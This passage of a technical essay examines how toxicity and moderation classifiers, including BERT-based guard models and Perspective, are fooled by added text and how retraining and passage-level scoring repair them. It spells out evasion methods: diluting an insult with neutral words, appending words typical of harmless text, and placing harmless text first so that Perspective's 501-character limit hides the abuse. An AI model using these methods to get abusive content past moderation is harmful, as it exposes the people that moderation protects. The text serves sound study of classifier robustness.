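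Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but many still contain averaging steps. BERT and most large language models use attention, which builds up a representation of a text from weighted averages of its words. The weights in each average sum to 1, so the words compete for them. Suppose the network gives one insulting word a raw attention score 3 points above that of every other word. With *m* other words, the insult's weight is

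e³ / (e³ + *m*)

Since e³ is about 20, the insult gets half of the attention when there are 20 other words and 1% when there are 2,000. A network can learn to widen the gap, so that diluting the insult takes more added text. Current moderation models are still sensitive to surrounding text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that the share of unsafe texts that 15 guard-model set-ups caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the surrounding neutral text grew, mainly because of dilution.

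### Words that count as evidence of harmlessness

A classifier learns which words are typical of harmless comments as well as which are typical of toxic ones. In the simplest statistical model, a word's weight is

*w* = log [ P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless) ]

If a word appears in 2% of toxic comments and 4% of harmless ones, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and each such word halves the odds that the comment is toxic. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. Adding ten of these words would divide the odds by 1,024 and lower the score to about 0.02. This model exaggerates the effect because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Logistic regression accounts for words that tend to occur together by fitting all the weights jointly, but it still adds up the weights of the words in a message.

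The classifier's weights are reasonable for ordinary comments, whose writers choose words to fit their message. For example, a comment full of words about sources and dates is probably about editing an article. Words added without regard to the message don't provide this evidence, but the classifier gives them the same weight. Their link to harmlessness is then a spurious correlation. Each link may be as weak as those Gardner and colleagues' test detects, but a few dozen weak links can outweigh a strong one.

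Length may also act as a cue. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short. A classifier could therefore treat words that are more common in longer comments as signs of harmlessness, even if their meaning is neutral.

Spam filters had the same weakness earlier. Pajola and colleagues compare their tests to "good word" attacks, in which spammers added words typical of legitimate mail. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) tested toxicity classifiers by adding distractor words. It counted a word as non-toxic if it was not among the 50,000 most strongly associated with toxicity. Such a word could be neutral or typical of harmless comments, so a drop in the score would not show whether dilution or harmless evidence had caused it. To separate these causes, a test has to vary the kind of word added as well as the number.

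### Text that the classifier never reads

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 90 English words. Talas and Hutchings discovered this in 2023 while studying song lyrics posted on a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise*. Of the 120 posts they labelled by hand, one that they considered insulting had a toxicity score of only 0.18. Its author had written a few harmless remarks before the lyrics. When they removed the remarks, the score rose to 0.63.

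They then put increasing amounts of harmless text in front of all 120 posts and measured the scores. At first the scores fell steadily, which is consistent with both dilution and harmless evidence. Once the harmless text filled the input limit, every post received the same score as the harmless text alone.

Users were unlikely to notice the limit because Perspective accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes, about 40 times as much text as it scored, and its response labeled the score as covering the entire text. Talas and Hutchings reported the problem to the Perspective team as a bug. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published documentation does not mention the limit.

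The limit also affects people who aren't trying to hide anything. The lyrics posts averaged 1,054 characters, and fewer than a quarter were short enough for Perspective to process in full. Researchers who scored long posts therefore often measured only the openings. The error is small when a text keeps the same tone throughout, as most lyrics do, but a long, polite complaint that ends in a threat could get a low score.

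Long texts can score low for reasons other than input limits. In *Beyond the Binary*, Talas, Leigh and Hutchings tested Perspective on posts from a harassment forum, which average more than 1,000 characters. Posts that people had labelled toxic or abusive scored higher on the whole, but a considerable share scored very low. The team also trained its own classifiers, including BERT, which can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ModernBERT, a newer version that can read 8,192. On toxic content, ModernBERT did better than a classifier built from decision trees, and BERT did worse. But dividing the posts into shorter pieces did not significantly improve the results, so the limit may not have been BERT's main problem. The forum's slang is another likely cause.

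Retraining cannot help a classifier use text beyond its input limit, because the classifier never receives that text. The operator can supply it by raising the limit or scoring the message in parts, since the text, unlike a missing parent comment, is part of the message.

### The word-appending tests of 2018

Pajola and colleagues measured how added words affected seven classifiers from earlier research. Two were trained on the Wikipedia attack data from Wulczyn and colleagues and used short strings of characters as features. The other five were trained on tweets and used whole words. Four of these were neural networks, and the fifth was a logistic regression that classified tweets as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither.

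The team appended 10 to 50 random words to every hateful text in the test sets and left the other texts unchanged. In one version the words came from a list of common English words, and in the other they came from the most frequent words in the non-hateful part of the classifier's training data. The team then retrained each classifier on its original data plus a padded copy of every text, hateful or not, and repeated the test. The table gives the F1 for the hateful class.

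| Classifier and training data | Original | Common words added | Same, after retraining | Words from non-hateful texts added | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Simple neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU network, hateful v. all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
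| CNN+GRU network, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| LSTM network, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, three classes of tweets | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The drops in F1 understate how many hateful texts the classifiers missed. The team padded only hateful texts, so the number of false positives stayed the same and F1 fell only because the classifiers found fewer hateful texts. If a classifier's precision and recall both started at 0.75, a fall in F1 to 0.48 means that recall fell to about 0.39. If both started at 0.69, the fall in F1 to 0.18 means that the classifier went from finding 69% of hateful texts to about 13%.

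The effect of adding common words depended on both the model and its training data. The LSTM and one of the CNN+GRU networks were trained on the same racist and sexist tweets, but the added words reduced the LSTM's score to 0.27 and the CNN+GRU's only to 0.64. Across different training data, the CNN+GRU design ranged from almost unusable to only mildly affected.

Comparing the two sources of added words helps to separate dilution from harmless evidence. If dilution were the only cause, the source would make no difference. For the Wikipedia classifiers, it changed F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02. But for the LSTM and the CNN+GRU network trained on the same tweets, words from the non-hateful class lowered F1 by 0.12 and 0.14 more than common English words did. The effect of harmless evidence is at least this large, because many common English words are probably also more frequent in non-hateful texts.

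A classifier can treat even an unfamiliar word as harmless. The CNN+GRU network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims saw only about 2,400 of them, so its vocabulary was small. It replaced every word it didn't know with the same placeholder. In a separate test on offensive tweets, Pajola and colleagues found that the network associated this placeholder with the non-hateful class, which may be one reason added words affected it so badly.

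Added text barely affected the three-class model, in which about 77% of tweets were labelled offensive, 17% neither and 6% hateful. The model is mainly at risk of mistaking a hateful tweet for an offensive one, and ordinary words are not evidence of offensiveness. They raise the score for "neither", but that score usually starts too low to become the highest. When the same tweets had only two labels, hateful and everything else, adding common words reduced a CNN+GRU network's performance from 0.43 to 0.04. The choice of classes may explain much of this difference, although the two models also differed in design.

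Pajola's thesis also includes a small experiment on model complexity. It combined 100 decision trees into a classifier for the Wikipedia data and varied the maximum number of successive tests in each tree from one to five. The deeper trees did better on ordinary test comments, but their performance fell more when common words were added. With one test per tree, the added words had no effect, but the classifier was the least accurate on ordinary comments. Pajola interprets this as a trade-off between performance and security. A simpler explanation is that 100 one-test trees can check at most 100 different words, so the classifier ignores most added words.

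### Is the label or the training data at fault?

When the added words were common ones, retraining brought all six two-class models back to within 0.07 of their original F1. When the words came from the non-hateful class, it brought five of the six to within 0.08. This recovery is evidence that the training data caused much of the problem. The padded copies used for retraining kept their original sentence-level labels, which didn't mark which words were hateful. The models still learned to disregard the added words because the new data included hateful texts with many unrelated words, which the old data had lacked.

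The random words appear equally often in hateful and non-hateful copies, so they don't help predict the label. In a model that adds up evidence from each word, any weight these words kept from the original data now causes errors on one class or the other, so training pushes it towards zero.

The labels still made the problem harder. When a 100-word comment contains one insult, a single label for the whole comment doesn't show which words are toxic, so the model has to work this out by comparing many comments. The padded copies made the comparison easier, but only because the researchers already knew that the added words were irrelevant. Span labels, which mark the toxic words directly, would give similar information about comments that nobody had padded.

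Among the two-class models, retraining helped least where hateful tweets were rarest. Pajola and colleagues suggest that the model came to associate the added words with the non-hateful class because most padded copies were non-hateful. But rarity alone shouldn't have this effect in a well-fitted model, since a word's weight depends on how much its frequency differs between classes, and the added words were equally common in both. A shortage of examples may be the better explanation. The data contained only 1,430 hateful tweets, few of which would show the model how to recognize hate among unrelated words. The three-class model, which had equally few hateful tweets, got worse with retraining.

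The tests also don't show how far the recovery extends, because each retrained model faced the same kind of added words it had trained on, in similar amounts. Borkan and colleagues found that a repair of this sort can be narrow when they examined the model that Dixon and colleagues had retrained with extra harmless passages. Bias did not improve for some identity groups, including Black and Asian people, for which the extra data contained no passages. Pajola and colleagues also didn't pad any harmless test texts, so their results don't show whether the retrained models would wrongly flag more of them.

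A model that averages its evidence could pass the retraining test and still dilute toxic evidence in longer messages. In the earlier example, the insult with twenty neutral words scored 0.35. Training could raise this to 0.73 by multiplying all the evidence by five, which gives the insult a total of 50 and the 25-word message a logit of 50/25 − 1 = 1. But the score would still drop below 0.5 once the message was longer than 50 words. The change would also raise the scores of short harmless remarks. A five-word remark with total evidence of 2 would go from 0.35 to 0.73.

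## How far does retraining remove learned shortcuts?

Retraining on padded text works only if someone knows in advance what the padding will look like. Broader methods need only a suspected shortcut, such as the mention of an identity. Developers group the training comments by whether the suspected cue is present and whether the comment is toxic, then measure accuracy in each group, the lowest of which is called the worst-group accuracy. The version of Civil Comments usually used for these tests has 16 overlapping groups, a toxic and a harmless one for each of eight identities. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a BERT classifier trained in the ordinary way averaged 92.1% accuracy but only 55.6% in its worst group.

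### Reweighting rare groups

Ordinary training minimizes the total penalty over all comments, so a small group has little influence on the model. Reweighting multiplies each comment's penalty by a weight that is larger for rarer groups:

weight = *N* / (*G* × *n*_g)

Here *N* is the number of comments, *G* is the number of groups and *n*_g is the size of the comment's group. The counts below are invented.

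| Group | Comments | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity mentioned | 8,600 | 0.29 | 2,500 |
| Toxic, no identity mentioned | 700 | 3.57 | 2,500 |
| Harmless, identity mentioned | 500 | 5.00 | 2,500 |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 200 | 12.50 | 2,500 |

Before weighting, 29% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of other comments, so the mention helps predict the label. Weighting makes both shares 50%, so the mention alone no longer helps predict it. Developers can get the same balance by discarding comments from the large groups or sampling the small groups more often.

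Reweighting makes the model train as if half of all comments were toxic, when the true figure in this example is 9%. Its scores may therefore be far from the real probabilities, much as Perspective's were after Jigsaw normalized them on a collection in which half the comments were toxic.

### Group DRO

Reweighting fixes the weights by group size, but a small group may be easy and a large one hard. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the average penalty of whichever group is currently worst:

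min over *θ* of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*)

The sum runs over the comments in group *g*, *θ* stands for the model's weights, and ℓ is the penalty on one comment, usually the cross-entropy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical way to solve this. The program keeps a share *q* for each group, and the shares sum to 1. At each step it computes the penalty on some examples from a group, multiplies that group's *q* by exp(*η* × penalty), where *η* is a small constant, and rescales the shares. It then adjusts the model, taking larger steps for groups with larger shares.

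Suppose two groups start with equal shares, their penalties are 1.2 and 0.2, and *η* is 0.1. If the program updates both, the harder group's share rises to 0.525. After 20 such updates with the same penalties, it would be 0.88.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorizes the training data, because every training penalty is then close to zero and no group is worse than another. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. Group DRO and ordinary training both classified almost every training photograph correctly, but only about 41.1% of new photographs in the worst group. The team then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stops a network from memorizing. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ordinary training.

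Group DRO also beat reweighting, slightly on images and by much more on sentence pairs that a model had to label as agreeing, contradicting or neither. On the sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with Group DRO. Reweighting seems to have overemphasized the rarest group there, making the model less accurate on the others.

### Retraining only the last layer

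Kirichenko and colleagues argue that most of a network does not need retraining. The earlier layers of a classifier turn a text into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds these up with a weight for each. If the features already include what is needed for a good decision, a developer only has to correct the weights. The procedure is short:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
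2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of those examples, which amounts to a logistic regression.

The main evidence that the features are good enough comes from images. A network trained on photographs in which 95% of water birds appeared over water, and 95% of land birds over land, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, so it had learned to recognize the birds even though its predictions relied on the background. They also tested the images that pair a digit with a car or truck, where networks' predictions had seemed not to depend on the photograph at all. If the digit matched the label in 99% of training images instead of all of them, a new last layer could predict the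 photograph's class almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, ran the same methods on Civil Comments. Their figures are for the minority group, and both sets are for BERT.

| Study and method | Worst or minority group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary training | 55.6% | 92.1% |
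| Kirichenko and colleagues, Group DRO | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, last layer | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Korakakis and colleagues, ordinary training | 63.5% | 85.2% |
| Korakakis and colleagues, Group DRO | 69.5% | 82.1% |
| Korakakis and colleagues, last layer | 69.8% | 83.7% |

The repaired models all end up near 70%, but their starting points differ by eight points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how well the baseline was trained. Average accuracy fell in every case, by 1.5 to 5 points.

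The balanced data seem to matter more than the two-stage procedure. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the group balance of each stage's data separately in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ordinary training only when the second stage's data were better balanced than the first's. On Civil Comments, a last layer retrained at a given balance did about as well as a whole network trained at that balance. Last-layer retraining still has a practical advantage, because developers need group labels for only a small set of comments.

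Retraining only the last layer doesn't remove the shortcut from the layers beneath it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy while the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Korakakis and colleagues tried to change the features instead. They used the mistakes of a small helper model to identify atypical comments, then blended the features of these comments with those of typical comments that had the same label during training. This reached 73.9% in the minority group and 84.7% on average, so text-only training is not limited to 70% in that group.

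### Adding edited examples

Adding minimally edited copies of training comments can also weaken a shortcut. Changing "you are an idiot" to "you are an expert" flips the label, so the model can fit both examples only by using the word that changed. Changing "I am a gay man" to "I am a tall man" leaves the label unchanged, so training penalizes the model for scoring the first sentence higher.

Most of the research uses edits that flip the label. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), such edits make up half of the training data for hate speech. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) used a similar mix in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* and examined how the models classified harmless texts that mention a group. The table gives their results for BERT.

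| Test | Harmless flagged, no edits | Harmless flagged, with edits | Harmful missed, no edits | Harmful missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

The edits reduced missed cases on all four tests but increased false positives on three. Part of the increase may come from flagging more texts. But label-flipping edits can also teach a model that gendered words make a sentence sexist, because replacing the gendered word is an easy way to make a sexist sentence harmless. Models trained only on such replacements tended to have the highest false-positive rates, and mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced the problem. Pairs that change the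 identity but keep the harmless label should counteract the false association more directly, though Sen and colleagues didn't train on any.

Writing edits by hand is slow. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those of three language models. For hate speech, human edits helped most on new data, and ChatGPT's were a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. The other two models often changed too little of a sentence to flip its label. One turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not like female managers teachers", which then entered the training data labelled as not sexist. Current language models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

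### What the repairs cost on Civil Comments

Worst-group accuracy depends on a single threshold, so it doesn't show what happens to the rest of the scores. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO in more detail. It uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested on 20,000.

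One of the measures is an AUC computed only on harmless comments that mention a group and toxic comments that don't. It is the chance that a random toxic comment from this set scores above a random harmless one. A low value means that the mention raises the scores of harmless comments above those of toxic ones. A second AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't.

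| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, harmless comments mentioning "white" v. toxic comments without it | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| AUC, toxic comments mentioning "white" v. harmless comments without it | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Harmless comments mentioning "white" that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Average gap between scores and true frequencies | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |

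With ordinary training, the classifier rated a harmless comment that mentioned white people as more toxic than a toxic comment that didn't mention them in 22% of pairs. Reweighting cut this to about 12%. The first AUC rose for all eight identities that Surana tested, and reweighting had the larger gain for seven of them.

The second AUC shows that much of the gain came from moving both toxic and harmless comments about a group down the ranking. After reweighting, toxic comments that mentioned white people ranked below harmless comments without the mention in 17% of pairs, up from 5% before. Among comments that mentioned a given group, the models ranked toxic above harmless no better than before. For "white", ordinary training gave an AUC of only 0.763 on this comparison.

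The increase in confident errors is large in percentage terms but involves few comments. The percentages are based on about 183 harmless comments mentioning white people. One scored above 0.9 before reweighting, and 19 did afterwards. Still, a site that automatically removes anything above 0.9 would have deleted all 19. One of Surana's examples is "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", which went from 0.68 to 0.99 with reweighting. Another contains the phrase "Nazi scum" and went from 0.88 to 0.99. Some raters would call the second comment rude, so its harmless label may be as doubtful as its score.

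Many sites use a classifier's confidence to decide which comments people should review. With ordinary training, the model's error rate was 5.35%. If people reviewed the 30% of comments it was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell to 0.75%. Reweighting made this handoff less effective, and with Group DRO the error rate on the remaining comments rose. For comments that mentioned white people, at least 14% of the automatic decisions were wrong under all three methods, however many comments people reviewed.

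Surana attributes the Group DRO result to scores that no longer match true frequencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores can be too high or too low and still rank the doubtful cases correctly. The run may also have been a poor example of the method. Comments that mentioned no identity ended up with 83% of the group weight, although the method is meant to protect the other groups. This is probably because batches of 16 comments seldom contained one from a rare group, so the program seldom raised those groups' shares. Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two repairs, and the evidence against reweighting doesn't depend on this problem with the Group DRO run.

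### Finding shortcuts without identity labels

Most of the methods so far require someone to name the shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. It proposed 1,695 patterns on Civil Comments. A second language model checks that each pattern's code matches its description. *UNMASK* also merges duplicates, keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, and then selects the ten strongest.

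A classifier may not rely on a pattern that is associated with a label in the data. To test whether it does, GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A human reviewer also checked 50 of the edited Civil Comments and found that 49 had kept their label. If the classifier's toxicity score falls reliably after the edits, the classifier relied on the pattern.

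All ten patterns passed when the edits could remove several at once. The table lists seven of them, with the drop in one BERT model's toxicity score for each.

| Pattern | Fall in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | 49.5 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 |
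| Religious keywords | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections and exclamations | 24.3 |

The other three concerned race, ethnicity and social issues such as sexism, with falls of 46 to 49 points. Each figure overstates the effect of its pattern, because an edit that removed "idiot" might also have removed "you". When the edits had to remove one pattern and leave the others in place, interjections no longer had a clear effect on BERT.

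Derogatory words had the largest effect, but they are the least convincing example of a spurious cue, because calling someone an idiot usually is toxic. The edited comments were meant to be just as toxic without those words, yet the classifier often failed to recognize them. In the same test on film reviews, removing words such as "terrible" while preserving the opinion changed the scores by less than one point. BERT had learned to recognize a bad review without its usual vocabulary, but not an insult. Some of the rewritten comments may have been milder than the originals, even if they were still toxic.

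The program repairs the classifier by using the patterns in place of identity labels. It groups comments by whether each pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic, balances the groups, and retrains the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's result varied by about two points between runs, so it is about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled identities. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

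Counting which words go with toxicity worked less well. The ten highest-ranking words were all insults, and balancing on them gave 64.8%. The automated patterns covered six of the eight identities in the test but missed "male" and "female". They are also limited to what a line of code can check, which excludes features such as an ironic tone.

Another repair that uses the same patterns also reduced errors in some groups while increasing them in others. It trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only the patterns, to make the classifier rely on them less. Compared with versions that used simpler patterns, it was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Its average accuracy across the 16 groups was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training.

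### Identical texts with different labels

All these methods change how a model weighs the words in its input, so none of them can make it correctly label two copies of the same text that should have different labels. If a text-only model flags "Nice work, as always" with probability *f*, its accuracy is *f* on the toxic copies and 1 − *f* on the harmless ones, so the lower of the two cannot exceed 50%.

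Group-robust training can make the score less useful here. If the labels were made in context, ordinary training gives the sentence a score equal to its true share of toxic uses, which was 0.30 in the earlier example. Reweighting the toxic and harmless copies so that each group has the same total weight changes the score to 0.50. Group DRO also gives 0.50, because it minimizes the larger of two penalties, −log *p* for toxic copies and −log(1 − *p*) for harmless ones, where *p* is the score. The larger penalty is smallest when the two are equal. Both methods would still give 0.50 if only 3% of the uses were toxic.

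Such sentences can also distort training on other comments. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that Group DRO can equalize the penalties only if the labels in every group are equally noisy. Otherwise the model memorizes the noise or the noisy group keeps a higher penalty. Missing context has the same effect as noise. If one group consisted of short replies that are each toxic in 30% of their uses, its average penalty could not fall below 0.61. If each text were toxic in 1% of its uses, the minimum would be 0.06. Group DRO would keep shifting weight to the short replies even when their scores could not be improved.

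When the same reply is toxic in one conversation and harmless in another, retraining the last layer fails because identical texts produce identical features. Training on edited examples also fails, because the editor can change only the words of the reply, and here only the parent comment differs. An editor could pair one reply with two different parent comments, but that would help only a model that reads the parent.

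### How many errors can retraining reach?

Defenders of retraining can reply that identical texts with opposite labels are a minority of the problem. A classifier that flags "I am a gay man" can improve without seeing the surrounding conversation. Results on two datasets support them. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments by 6 to 16 points without adding information to the input, and training on edited examples reduced both kinds of error on HateCheck by more than half. If the earlier estimate is right that about a third of abusive comments depend on the thread, the other two thirds can be judged from their text alone.

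The reply is sound, but these benchmarks can't establish how common each kind of error is. HateCheck excludes cases that need context. The Civil Comments raters never saw the threads, so the test can't detect mistakes caused by missing threads. The errors that remain in the worst group must therefore come from poor rules or from disagreement among raters.

Retraining is also worth trying first because it is quick and cheap. Fitting a new last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, and one run of UNMASK's search and editing on sentence pairs cost about $10 in language model fees. Labelling comments in their threads costs far more. Retraining can fix only the mistakes that people can correct from the text alone. To estimate how many of these there are on their own site, a developer could show people a sample of the classifier's mistakes, first alone and then in the thread.

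## Do passage-level labels and scores solve the problem of added text?

A classifier that averages evidence across a message can miss an insult surrounded by harmless words, and retraining it on padded messages helps mainly against similar padding. Another approach is to judge smaller pieces of text, either by having raters mark which words are toxic or by having a program score each passage separately and flag the message if any score is high enough. Both methods can make padding less effective, but sometimes the added words make a message harmless, as in "He called her an idiot, and that was cruel."

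### Marking the toxic words

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the toxic words in a post. The team collected span labels for 10,629 Civil Comments posts. Most of each post's original raters had already called it toxic. Up to seven new raters then highlighted the toxic parts of each post. A rater who thought the post was not toxic, or that all of it was, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. The team counted a character as toxic if most of the post's new raters had highlighted it.

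Raters agreed moderately well on which characters to mark. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.61 on 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 in larger samples. Most marked spans in the training set were single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot".

Some toxic posts ended up with no words labelled toxic, such as "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." The majority rule can cause this even when every rater objects to a post. If three of seven raters highlighted "despicable piece of trash" and the other four ticked the box for the whole post, no character would have a majority. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) counts 485 posts without a toxic span among the 7,939 in the training set, or 6%. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that an expression can also be toxic as a whole when none of its words is toxic individually.

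The competition scored each system by its F1 on the characters of each post, averaged over all test posts. On a post without a toxic span, a system got 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best entry, three BERT-based models that vote | 0.708 |
| Median entry | 0.676 |
| Word list built from the training spans | 0.650 |
| BERT trained on whole-post labels, with SHAP | 0.599 |
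| Random characters | 0.122 |

The word list came within six points of the best entry and had higher precision, so recognizing common insults was enough for a fairly good score. Every post in the test was already known to be toxic, so the test did not penalize systems that could not tell an insult from a harmless report of one. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that future competitions also require systems to decide whether a post is toxic.

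The BERT model in the fourth row was trained on labels for whole posts, not spans. SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score, picked out the toxic words. The result shows that a model can learn a good deal about where the toxicity is from whole-post labels.

### Training a classifier on highlighted words

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used highlighted words to train the classifier itself. Three workers labelled each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network, as hateful, offensive or normal. When most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and the average post in the collection had 23.

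Annotators agree about as well on a text's label as on which words to highlight as evidence for it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the HateXplain labels and 0.49 for the highlights. In a Portuguese collection labelled by two experts, the figures were 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights.

Mathew and colleagues trained the model to match its attention weights to the raters' highlights, penalizing any difference. For normal posts, the target was equal attention to every word. BERT's F1, averaged over the three classes, rose only from 0.674 to 0.687. The gain was larger, from 0.709 to 0.745, on a combined AUC that compares harmless posts that mention a group with toxic posts that don't.

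But after this training, BERT's attention matched the human highlights less well, with F1 falling from 0.497 to 0.411, possibly because the penalty applied only to the network's last layer, where each word's representation already contains information from the other words. A second, simpler network did match the highlights better after the same kind of training.

These experiments did not include padded posts. Training on highlights may teach a model to ignore irrelevant words in a 23-word post, but an insult could still affect the score less in a much longer text. Highlights are also scarce. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which adds word-level labels in Hindi, Telugu and English, describes HateXplain as one of the few data sets with such labels for English hate speech.

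### Toxic if any passage is toxic

Multiple-instance learning can train a passage-level classifier without span labels. It treats a text as a set of passages and assumes that the text is toxic if at least one passage is. The method came from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and binds to its target if at least one shape fits, but the training data record only whether the molecule binds. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025) notes that most multiple-instance learning work on language uses sentences or paragraphs as the passages.

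Suppose a model gives the passages toxicity probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Two common rules for combining them are

maximum: *P* = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

product: *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The product rule gives the probability that at least one passage is toxic, if the passages are independent. The examples below use invented scores.

| Message | Average | Maximum | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
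| One insult (0.90) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The insult and four harmless sentences (0.02 each) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Three mild jibes (0.40 each) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Fifty harmless sentences (0.02 each) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Neither rule lets the four harmless sentences hide the insult. The product rule can also catch hostility spread over several jibes, each too mild to be flagged alone. Its weakness is that low scores add up, so a text whose sentences each score 0.02 exceeds a threshold of 0.5 once it has 35 of them.

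The rules also train the model differently. Suppose a message labelled toxic has passages that score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the maximum rule, training raises only the highest score, even if a different passage is the toxic one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that giving all the credit to one passage can make training unstable. The product rule pushes up the logits of all three passages, by amounts in the ratio 6:3:1, so a passage that the model underrated at first can still catch up.

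Taking the maximum works best if the network processes each piece of text before combining the pieces. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found this in a related task, detecting false statements in language models' answers. Taking the maximum did worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings when the network combined raw features, but better in all twelve when it first processed each token's features separately.

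Researchers already use the maximum rule to score long texts. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) measures toxicity in reviews of scientific papers with a BERT-type classifier that reads 510 tokens at a time. The paper splits longer reviews into windows that start every 256 tokens, and labels a review toxic if any window is. Because the windows overlap, at least one contains the whole of any short insult. But the other text in a 510-token window can still dilute a five-word insult.

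### The spam-filter experiments of 2008

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested whether this approach protects spam filters from added words. They sorted 36,674 emails by date into 11 sets, trained filters on each set and tested them on the next. They then added up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail to half of the spam in the test sets. Their filters scored each part of an email with logistic regression and combined the scores with the product rule.

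The simplest filter cut each email in half. Another sorted the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail, and neutral ones. The table gives each filter's recall with its threshold set so that 90% of the emails it flagged were spam. The last column estimates recall on the padded messages, assuming each filter still caught the untouched spam at its original rate.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam | Padded spam only, estimate |
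|---|---|---|---|
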